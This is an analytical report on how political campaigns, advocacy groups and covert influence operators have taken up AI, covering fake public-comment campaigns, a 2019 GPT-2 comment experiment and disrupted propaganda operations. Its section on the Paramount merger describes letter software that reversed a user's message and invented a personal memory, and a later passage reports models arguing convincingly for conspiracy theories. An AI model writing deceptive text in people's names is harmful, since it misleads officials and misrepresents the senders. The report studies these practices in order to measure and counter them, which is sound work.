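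The share of campaigns with someone working for them who uses AI daily could be higher or lower than the share of consultants who do. Suppose a Senate campaign hires three consultants, each with a 57 percent chance of using AI daily. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them uses it daily would be 1 − 0.43³, or 92 percent. The share may therefore be much higher among professionally run campaigns than among consultants. A candidate for a town council may have no consultant at all, and no survey covers such campaigns.

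AI has also moved quickly in advertising. Online ads reached 2 to 3 percent of political ad spending in 2016, more than twenty years after the web became a consumer product, while AI-made ads reached a similar share four years after ChatGPT. This comparison overstates the speed of AI adoption, because an ad can count as AI-made even if AI supplied only one scene, and because replacing a film crew is easier than moving a budget from television to the internet. AI-made ads are still far below a quarter of spending, the threshold for deep use.

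The surveys can show fast adoption while the detectors show shallow use, because the surveys count people who use AI and the detectors measure how much text it produced. If, to use invented numbers, 60 percent of campaigns used AI for a quarter of the text they published, and editing hid half of that AI text from a detector, the detector would flag 7.5 percent of all campaign text. That is about what Gueorguieva and colleagues found, even though most campaigns in this example use AI. Their data also end in 2025, before the second AAPC survey.

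Many uses of AI leave no content to detect. Among the candidates in the study, 129 had reported paying for AI tools, most often outreach or logistics tools such as Prompt.io, the fundraising-call service CallTime AI and the transcription service Otter. The detectors found no AI-made content from 48 percent of these 129 candidates.

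## How fast advocacy groups have taken up AI

Advocacy groups seem to have been slow to use AI to send officials large numbers of letters in the names of people who did not write them, an abuse that people warned about early. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes an experiment in October 2019 in which Max Weiss sent a government agency about a thousand AI-written comments. The best-known suspected use by a paid campaign came in 2025, and the company that supplied the software denies that AI wrote the letters. Researchers have mostly counted comments and web pages instead of organizations, so it is harder to tell how many groups use AI for ordinary work.

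### How advocacy groups differ from campaigns

Advocacy groups last for years, so they have longer to benefit from training their staff to use AI, as they did from building mailing lists. This should lead them to use AI more deeply, more than it leads them to start sooner. They also have old software, boards to consult and members who may object, so they could easily start later than a campaign that hires new staff every two years.

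Advocacy groups often need to persuade a few officials instead of thousands of voters. A federal agency has to consider the relevant comments it receives on a proposed rule, but it can disregard duplicates. Software that words every letter differently is therefore more useful to an advocacy group than to a campaign, which can send every voter the same leaflet. But lobbyists may need the same officials' trust next year, so the risk of being caught should discourage established groups from sending false letters.

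No election forces an advocacy group to choose its tools by a certain date, so some groups will put the decision off. But agencies set deadlines for public comments. Weiss notes that federal comment periods last at least 30 days and generally at least 60, and a group that follows several issues may face many of them in a year. It can try a tool in March and again in May, so groups should adopt tools more steadily than candidates, who adopt them in steps.

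### Form letters and email petitions

Advocacy groups mass-produced messages to officials long before AI. They handed out printed postcards and later used mail merge, which inserts each supporter's name and address into a standard letter. In September 1998, less than four years after Netscape released its browser, the liberal group MoveOn began as an email petition asking Congress to censure President Clinton and move on. A 2002 law required federal agencies to accept comments online, which made sending them in bulk much easier.

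The share of advocacy groups that used each tool is hard to estimate because no single list covers them all, as a ballot does for candidates. A sample of national lobbies would give a very different answer from a sample of neighborhood associations. Social media adoption is hard to estimate for the same reason, since the counts that best date it cover candidates and members of Congress rather than advocacy groups.

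The volume of messages is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to how many groups are involved, because a few groups using a tool can produce most of the messages. In 2017 the FCC received a record 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Weiss cites an analysis that attributes 17 million of them, or 77 percent, to twenty campaigns of duplicated comments.

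### The false comments of 2017

Most of the net neutrality comments were fraudulent. In May 2021 the New York attorney general's office reported that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel (2021). According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Elections, *AB 1736* (2026), contractors for the broadband industry submitted more than 8.5 million of these, a 19-year-old college student submitted over 7.7 million under names and addresses that his software had made up, and an unknown party submitted another 1.6 million.

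To collect comments, the industry group Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The firm claimed that more than 1.5 million people had seen its ads and agreed to send a comment. It had actually copied about 1.4 million names from a data breach posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, although the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs. A survey of the companies that paid would therefore have missed the fraud even if everyone had answered honestly.

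The contractors did not need AI, because search-and-replace programs produced much of the text by building sentences from interchangeable parts. Weiss gives an example in which eight parts with three options each yield 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of one sentence. Researchers later identified the comments by looking for the repeated parts. Gail Pellerin, the California legislator who wrote AB 1736, mistakenly said that AI had generated the FCC comments.

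Penalties came late and were small. In 2021 three companies responsible for 5.4 million comments agreed to pay more than $4.4 million, a little over 80 cents per comment. Three others settled for $615,000 in 2023, six years after the comments were filed (Insurance Journal, 2023).

### The 2019 experiment

Weiss was a Harvard undergraduate who had learned how much advocacy groups valued comment periods, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020). He wanted to know whether an agency could still spot false comments if no two used the same text. He took the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year, and trained it further on comments from earlier consultations. He then wrote a program to submit the comments it generated to a federal website collecting opinions on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

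Between October 26 and 30, 2019, the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3 percent of the 1,810 the agency received. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. He also asked 108 people recruited online to sort a selection of comments into real and generated. After training on easier examples, they were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Agency staff who know the subject might do better, but they would also have far more comments to read.

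The model and its training code were free, so any advocacy group with a competent programmer could have done the same in 2019. In May 2021, Schneier on Security (2021) argued that investigators had caught the net neutrality fraud because it was crude, and warned that AI could now produce convincing comments in enormous numbers.

### The Southern California air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules meant to move households from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself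 as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he did not say who had paid for the campaign.

There is some evidence that the emails used people's names without permission. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. Even if those five were typical, the unauthorized share of the whole batch could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Staff also found several messages sent from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and one that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written.

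The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker. CiviClick's chief executive says the company offers AI tools but did not use them in this campaign. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district never definitively concluded that AI had generated the comments. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so a response rate of about 4 percent would have produced 20,000 genuine messages.

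The emails' effect on the result is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had made the difference, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, which a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the named senders had not written them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an industry-backed coalition sent emails about air-quality rules through Speak4, a platform that advertises its AI features, according to opponents quoted by CleanTechnica (2026). Ten of the named senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they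 had sent nothing. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. In these campaigns, there is better evidence that people's names were used without their consent than that AI was used.

### A letter that reversed its sender's opinion

A campaign in August 2026 provides much clearer evidence of AI writing. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, urging them to write to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was suing to stop Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. The group had incorporated only that June, according to The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026). It refused to name its donors but said it was independent of Paramount and denied being an astroturf group, one that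 imitates a grassroots movement on behalf of a hidden sponsor.

Rachel Antell, an archival producer who opposes the merger, tested the group's website on August 20 and described the result in The Contrarian. She typed a 14-word message thanking Bonta for working to block the deal. The software returned a letter with her name and address, asking him to drop his opposition and recounting an invented memory of struggling to find work. Antell could read the letter before deciding whether to send it, so her test doesn't prove that a false letter reached Bonta.

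Tanner Kelly, the group's spokesman, also founded the company that supplied the software. He calls the letters "AI-assisted". Antell reports in a second article in The Contrarian that Kelly admitted she had uncovered "something that should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards. He also objected that she had knowingly given a contrary answer to an advocacy campaign. The website's survey then closed.

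The second article describes an earlier campaign the group ran in Knoxville, Tennessee, supporting surveillance cameras. A resident said that if people's answers favored the cameras, the website wrote a message and sent it straight to county officials in their names. If this is accurate, the campaign sent AI-written messages without people's permission, but the claim comes from one person.

### How long was the lag?

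| Case | Date | Years after Weiss's experiment | Years after ChatGPT's release | Did AI write the letters? | Did the named senders agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California air rules | June 2025 | 5.6 | 2.5 | Supplier denies it | Three of the five who replied had not |
| Paramount merger | August 2026 | 6.8 | 3.7 | Yes | The known draft needed the sender's approval |

Neither case establishes both that AI wrote the comments and that the people named on them had not consented. The first confirmed use of AI to write such comments without consent therefore has no firm date, and the lag from demonstration to documented use is at least five and a half years. Even counted from ChatGPT's release, the lag is longer than zero to two years, the best starting range for first use of a cheap tool.

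The lag may be long partly because AI solved only a minor problem for dishonest campaigns. Search-and-replace programs could already produce millions of comments for almost nothing. Real names and addresses were scarce enough that contractors stole them. AI mainly helps by making the comments harder to trace, which matters only if a campaign expects someone to try to trace them.

The documented lag may also look long because earlier cases went unnoticed. AI can write comments without the repeated wording that would expose them, and California officials became suspicious because of the volume of comments and some careless mistakes. Eight months passed between the air board's vote and the Times report, and the full account of the 2017 fraud took four years to emerge. A campaign that sent false comments in autumn 2026 might not come to light until 2027 or much later. The documented lag is therefore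 best treated as an upper limit on the real one.

Legal penalties were probably not much of a deterrent. California has long banned lobbyists from sending state officials letters in false names, but the state's records show only one enforcement case, a $2,000 fine in 2012. AB 1736, listed in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation 7.13.2026* (2026), extends the ban to organizations that employ lobbyists. The underlying law doesn't cover lobbying of local agencies, so it probably would not have applied to the air-district campaigns.

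Honest uses of AI can overwhelm officials too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes Objector, a British service built by a couple who had spent hundreds of hours opposing a planning application. Objector searches a planning application for grounds to object, then writes letters and speeches for residents who really oppose it. Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), reported that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. Such systems could also block sincere comments from residents who used a chatbot to write them.

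### Ordinary use by nonprofits and lobbyists

Evidence on advocacy groups' ordinary use of AI is thin. Some of the consultants in the AAPC surveys work on issue advocacy, but their answers can't be used to estimate the share of advocacy groups that use AI. The share of published text that AI wrote or edited is a rough measure of how heavily organizations use it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, AI had written or edited 14.6 percent of web pages on .org domains, compared with 29.5 percent on .com and 5.8 percent on .gov. Many nonprofits use .org addresses, but so do many other organizations.

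Formal filings seem to contain even less AI text. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used the detector Pangram to check 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, most of them from companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations. Pangram classified 91 percent as fully human-written. The remaining 9 percent is close to the 7.5 percent that Pangram found in the text of candidates' websites. Neither proceeding attracted a mass comment campaign, where AI text would be most likely to appear.

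These figures leave out internal work, so they can't show whether half of nonprofits, trade associations or lobbying firms use AI. Finding out would take a survey that samples organizations.

Comments still seem to be useful across federal rulemaking. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to the rules they concern and finds that about a third of the time, commenters bring specialized knowledge. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11 to 26 percent of the time. But these are averages over thousands of rules, and mass campaigns could have overwhelmed a few of them without changing the averages much. The net neutrality proceeding alone drew more than half as many comments as the whole DOCKET collection.

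DOCKET also asked language models how proposed rules should change and compared their answers with real comments. The models wrote fluently but mostly repeated points that government bodies and companies had made. They rarely raised the concerns of unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to write from one of those perspectives. A trade association could therefore probably use a chatbot's first draft with fewer changes than a labor union could.

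## How fast covert influence operators have taken up AI

Covert influence operators seem to have taken up AI about as fast as open campaigns have. Fake accounts were using AI-generated faces within ten months of the software's public release, and a propaganda site linked to Russia was publishing language-model text within ten months of ChatGPT's release. By 2022, most of the covert networks that Meta removed had at least some AI-generated profile photos. These dates come only from operators who were caught, so others may have started sooner.

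### Reasons to expect fast or slow adoption

Fear of backlash slows campaigns' public use of AI, but it matters little to covert operators, who don't put their names on their messages and have no legal department to consult. *Generative Propaganda*, a study based on interviews in India and Taiwan, found that Indian political consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks, a precaution that people working under false identities don't need.

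AI can also replace much of the labor in covert work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the peak of its 2016 campaign in the United States. That is only about two and a half items per person a week, so many of the staff probably had other duties, but wages must have been a large expense. Foreign operators also have to write in languages they may not know well, which is rarely a problem for a candidate's own staff.

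On the other hand, operators who already have cheap workers may see no need for AI. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was new, called paid pro-government commenting in China "a very ripe task for automation". It also cited a study that used 2016 data and found that the Chinese state was not automating its propaganda, although simple bots had existed for years.

Using a commercial chatbot also creates a new risk for operators, because the company that runs it can examine their requests, ban them and publish what it finds. A small operator may lack the money or skill to build a private alternative.

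Quotas probably speed up adoption but make the results worse. If managers count posts, AI helps their staff meet the target immediately, and nobody has to find out whether the posts persuade anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform aimed at Malaysia, where one request was for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister, which would be much easier to supply than a million real readers.

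### Faces, presenters and text

| Capability | Public release | First documented covert use | Lag | Later spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic faces | February 2019 | December 2019 | 10 months | Over two thirds of networks Meta removed in 2022 |
| Video presenters | About 2020 | 2023 | 2–3 years | In several operations; share unknown |
| Text from language models | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | September 2023 | 10 months | In operations from at least four countries by May 2024; share unknown |

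In February 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia published the code for a program that generated realistic faces, and a website soon showed a new face to every visitor. That June, journalists reported on a LinkedIn profile with an AI-generated face. Experts suspected that a spy ran it, but its purpose seemed to be espionage rather than influence. In December 2019 Facebook removed more than 900 accounts, pages and groups run from Vietnam and the United States that had promoted pro-Trump material. Many of the fake accounts had AI-generated faces, which was the first known large-scale use of such faces in an influence operation.

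Meta reported at the end of 2022 that more than two thirds of the covert networks it had removed that year included accounts that probably had AI-generated faces. By this measure, most networks were using the technology less than four years after its release, within the two to six years that campaigns took to adopt cheap tools. But Meta's figure counts a network even if only a few of its accounts used AI. It also covers only networks that Meta found, and visible flaws in early AI-generated faces may have helped it find those networks.

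Operators took longer to adopt AI-generated presenters than AI-generated faces. The British company Synthesia began selling software that makes videos with lifelike speakers in about 2020. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review for the research firm Graphika, reports that the pro-China network Spamouflage promoted videos with AI-generated news anchors in 2023. The anchors' lips did not match their words. Presenters are also less useful than faces to most operators, since every fake account needs a profile photo but few need a news program.

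For text, the lag depends on the date from which it is counted. The Russian-linked site DC Weekly began publishing AI-written articles on September 20, 2023. A stray note in one article mentioned GPT-3, which had been open to all developers since November 2021. If the site did use GPT-3, the lag is 22 months instead of ten. The Russian campaign known as Doppelganger was experimenting with AI at about the same time, but CyberScoop reported that Meta's analysts saw little sign of real users spreading its fake news outlets.

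None of this shows that covert operators adopted AI first. The Republican National Committee released its video of AI-generated images five months after ChatGPT came out. The earliest firmly dated covert use of a language model came five months after that video. The two cases involved different kinds of AI, and an undetected operator could easily have used AI before either.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

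DC Weekly is a rare case where researchers could measure what AI changed. For *Generative propaganda* (unrelated to the interview study of the same name), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) downloaded its complete archive after identifying the operation but before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

Until September 20, the site copied articles word for word from a few partisan outlets and sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published the same day. Notes left in the text by mistake showed that the operators had asked for a particular political slant and used AI to help choose stories.

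The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in earlier, busier months. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because activity had fallen sharply in the two months before the change, and a comparison with those two months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators hired staff or reorganized at the same time.

The range of subjects grew too. Wack and colleagues estimated how evenly each article was spread across 28 topics, and the average entropy, their measure of this spread, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site could now draw on mainstream American news and Russian state media because AI could translate the articles and add the slant. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This was a fairly demanding comparison because people at other outlets had written the earlier articles.

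Most of DC Weekly's articles probably served to make it look like a real newspaper, so the 2.4-fold rise in articles does not show that the site deceived 2.4 times as many people. The operation succeeded with more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including some members of Congress, repeated these stories. AI made the background articles cheaper to produce, and the operators soon put up similar sites under other names.

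DC Weekly switched almost overnight from copying nearly everything it published to rewriting most of it with AI. No open campaign is known to have done the same with its published material.

### How fast organized manipulation spread before AI

The Oxford Internet Institute found that governments or political parties ran organized campaigns to manipulate social media in 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018, 70 in 2019 and 81 in 2020. Most of this activity relied on paid commenters, fake accounts and simple bots, so the counts show roughly how fast covert methods spread before generative AI.

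As with campaign websites, the estimated speed depends on the assumed ceiling, which here is the number of countries that eventually take part. A logistic curve fitted to the four counts has a 10-to-90 time of about nine years if the ceiling is all of the world's roughly 195 countries, and a little over four years if it is 90.

The true spread was probably slower than the counts suggest. The researchers relied heavily on news reports, and journalists looked much harder for manipulation after the 2016 US election. Some of the 53 countries added between 2017 and 2020 had probably been practicing it for years. The series also has no start date, so it can't be used to calculate an adoption lag. Each country counts once, whether it has one small team or fifty.

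AI may bring in new operators as well as give existing ones a new tool. An investigator at the detection company Alethea said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence. In two of the nine operations that Anthropic describes, an advertising or marketing firm ran the campaign alongside its ordinary business. An adoption rate among established operators would leave out such newcomers.

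### The share of incidents that involve AI

The closest thing to an adoption series for AI comes from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI in about one in four. Odessa Journal's *Social media flooded as Russian and Chinese AI operations spike across Europe* puts the number of incidents involving AI at 147, up 259 percent on 2024, which implies about 41 that year. The previous annual EEAS report covered 505 incidents, so the share rose from about 8 percent to 27 percent.

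A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, rises from 10 to 90 percent in about three years, the same time Facebook took among House candidates. The match may well be a coincidence. One operator can be behind dozens of incidents, so a few busy networks could have produced most of the increase. The EEAS also warns that its sample is selective and doesn't represent all foreign manipulation.

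The foreword to the same report calls AI "fully embedded" in Russian and Chinese operations, which is hard to reconcile with the analysts finding no AI in three quarters of incidents. Some of those incidents surely involved AI text that nobody recognized. Interviews and documents also tend to describe more AI use than actually occurs. Wallner, Copeland and Giustozzi (2025) found that people in Russian influence networks increasingly see AI as central to future operations, but those expectations are weak evidence of current use. In leaked papers, the Chinese company GoLaxy claims to have an advanced AI system for tailoring messages, but by November 2025 Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign using such a system.

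### What AI companies have reported

OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale to rate the operations they find. The scale runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. The table gives the published ratings for some of the best-documented cases.

| Report | Operation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Five operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia | None above 2 |
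| OpenAI, October 2024 | News operation aimed at Africa | 3 at first |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Fake research institute linked to Russia | Low 3 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Turkish firm's platform aimed at Malaysia | 2 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | 4 |
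| OpenAI, October 2026 | Iranian network of invented journalists | 4 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Russian front organization in Latin America | 5 |

The May 2024 ratings come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), and the rating for the fake institute comes from the Council on Foreign Relations.

Many of these operations had tiny audiences. When OpenAI (2025) revisited the news operation aimed at Africa, the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. Its AI newsreader had about 1,900 followers each on YouTube and TikTok. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people read most of them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traced two groups of accounts to China, and neither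 reached a meaningful audience.

The ratings of 4 and 5 probably don't mean that AI had begun to make covert campaigns effective by late 2026. The details of the two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, point to a different explanation.

The Russian operators apparently controlled a research center in Latin America whose local employees wrote much of its material without knowing whom they worked for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. They also used it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*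 (2026) describes a false recording about water supplies in La Paz that drew an official denial from the Bolivian government.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen established outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. They also used it to generate batches of comments in English and Persian, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these drew few likes, views or replies.

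Distribution therefore seems to have mattered more than AI. In Anthropic's cases, too, operations reached their largest real audiences through state media, including radio and television. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly found that results varied widely among operations that used AI-generated content.

Operators vary just as much in how deeply they use AI. Using it to write a report to a boss, like using it to write a consultant's proposal to a client, doesn't count as using AI for influence, so the Russian operation in Latin America used AI less deeply than its many requests to ChatGPT would suggest. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding in October 2025 that the users it banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. A year later that was no longer true of every operator. The French agency had automated most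 of its writing, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude even to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

Outside analysts mostly describe AI as an aid to familiar methods. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concludes that AI almost certainly improved Iran's influence capabilities without fundamentally changing its strategy. In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown, Stanford and OpenAI predicted that language models would make covert operations larger, more credible and harder to discover. Nearly three years later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that speed and scale had increased but quality was still low.

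### Operators nobody caught

As with false public comments, the documented lags are upper limits, because a covert operator's first use becomes known only if someone exposes it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new operator starts using a tool every two months, beginning in month two, and investigators eventually expose one operator in five. On average, the first operator they expose will be the fifth to have started, in month ten, eight months after the true first use. If investigators exposed only one in ten, it would be the tenth, in month twenty. Adoption would look half as fast even though the operators had behaved the same way.

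Operations discovered late are less of a problem for measuring adoption than those never discovered, because investigators can often work out the dates afterward. DC Weekly's archive let them date its change to AI to a single day. The Iranian network's first known article appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI described the operation. An operation that closes without leaving an archive or attracting suspicion is never counted.

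The known cases probably also overrepresent careless operators. Investigators recognized DC Weekly's use of AI partly from notes its operators forgot to delete. If careful operators leave no such traces, some of the poor quality that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe is there because careless operators are caught more often. But journalists and rival governments would find it hard to miss a campaign that reached millions of people, so the unknown operations are more likely to be small or narrowly aimed.

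Influence operators who use commercial chatbots can be discovered through that use, a risk that operators who avoid them don't run. Fact-checkers had already challenged some of the false stories in Latin America, but the link to Russia came from reports that the operators wrote to their superiors with ChatGPT (Huo, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). A user connected to Chinese law enforcement also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which revealed what OpenAI considered a large and sustained effort (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026).

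For the same reason, AI companies' reports can't show what share of covert operators use AI. Everyone in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT, because OpenAI found them through their use of it. Meta and the EEAS track operations whether or not they use AI, so their figures can at least be expressed as shares. Each AI company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video software. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects professional operators to prefer models that run on their own computers, and knows of no government agency or platform that systematically identifies large operations relying on AI.

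Detection may be getting worse in the United States. Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency had each cut the offices that shared information with companies about foreign influence operations. If fewer people are looking, the documented lags could be longer for AI agents and other new tools than for AI-generated faces and text, even if operators adopt the new tools sooner.

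## From adoption rates to forecasts of misuse

Suppose an election official in December 2026 wants to know how much AI deception to expect in 2028. The adoption record can help only if four premises hold:

1. Past campaign tools are a fair reference class for AI.
2. The forecaster knows the start date.
3. People who misuse AI adopt it at a rate related to that of lawful users.
4. Use produces harm.

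Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the four premises had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all of them were true.

### Premise 1: past campaign tools are a fair guide

The campaigns now adopting AI have much the same calendar, budgets and consultants as the ones that adopted websites and Facebook. So far, regular AI use among consultants has spread about as fast as Facebook did among House candidates, which is near the fast end of the range for earlier campaign tools but still within it.

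There is a good case that AI will spread faster than that. Television campaigning could spread only once households had bought sets, and voter modelling only once voter lists were computerized. A chatbot runs on phones and laptops that people already own, costs little or nothing, and can help with almost any office task. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports survey results showing that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only about 20 percent three years after the first mass-market model. AI's generality matters for misuse in particular, because a campaign that pays for a chatbot to summarize the news can use the same chatbot to write fake news.

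Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace of AI adoption depends on institutions. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," they pointed out that the use Bick, Blandin and Deming had measured amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, because most people used AI infrequently. They also noted that buying a computer was a bigger commitment than using a chatbot because it cost far more. They compare AI to electric power, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

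These two views mostly concern different thresholds, majority use and depth of use, so a forecaster can keep the old reference class but compare AI with different technologies from it depending on the question. Facebook is a reasonable guide to when half of campaigns will use a new AI product, while broadcasting and online advertising are better guides to when that product will take up a quarter of their budgets.

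Unlike every earlier tool, AI can help people adopt it. A staff member can ask an AI agent to install software, connect it to the voter file and explain the results. A shortage of skilled staff held back voter modelling for years, and agents could shorten that kind of delay. They can't shorten the wait between elections or remove a candidate's nervousness about approving an ad. Past adoption rates are therefore more likely to underestimate how quickly organizations will use AI for private work than for anything voters see.

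### Premise 2: the start date is known

This premise is sound for chatbots, since ordinary campaigns could start using ChatGPT in November 2022. Agents are harder to date because OpenAI released a web-browsing agent in January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month, then a broader one in July 2025 that was also open to those paying $20. In the AAPC survey of March 2026, 13 percent of consultants actively used agents. That is a gain of about 11 percentage points a year if counted from January 2025, or almost 20 if counted from July.

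If a tool doesn't exist yet, a forecaster has to predict its release date as well as the lag between release and majority use. Suppose a forecaster expects that software able to run a convincing fake news outlet by itself will go on sale in 2028, give or take two years. Adding the usual lag of two to six years gives a date between 2028 and 2036, which is too wide a range to plan around.

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by making the forecast conditional on the release date. A forecast that half of campaigns will adopt a product within six years of release can be right whatever the release date, but an official who has to hire staff for 2028 can't do much with it until the product is on sale. Once a survey has measured current use, the start date matters less, because forecasters can project a logistic curve from the current share and a speed of adoption.

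### Premise 3: misusers adopt at a related rate

Honest and dishonest users buy the same products, and sometimes they are the same people. One consultant told the AAPC that while judging that year's Pollies, the association's awards, they saw entries that used AI to create falsified video of opposing candidates. After ChatGPT's release, the first known uses by open campaigners and covert operators also came within months of each other.

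Still, using AI more doesn't seem to make people more willing to deceive with it. The share of consultants who accepted undisclosed fictional voters barely changed between the two AAPC surveys, even though daily AI use grew quickly. In 2026, 5 percent of daily users and 4 percent of everyone else found the practice acceptable.

Misuse also depends on who adopts first. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 consultants would deceive voters if they had the tools. If those 50 are spread evenly among early and late adopters, a rise in daily use from 34 to 57 percent increases the number of them using the tools from 17 to about 29. If all 50 are among the first to adopt, the number is 50 at both dates, and misuse stays flat while total daily use grows by two thirds.

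AI companies can also slow misuse without slowing other uses. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most did it well, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. A dishonest operator needs only one capable model that will comply with the request, so a forecast of misuse should count from the date such a model appears, which may be later than the start date for lawful use.

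Adoption rates among lawful users therefore support only a limited conclusion about misuse. Once most lawful users find a tool cheap and easy to use, dishonest users can probably use it too. How many do so depends on motives, penalties and refusals, which an adoption curve doesn't measure.

### Premise 4: use produces harm

AI can persuade people who are willing to talk to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The elite debaters among the human persuaders included four world champions, who helped choose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize.

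| Human persuader | Shift in views, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

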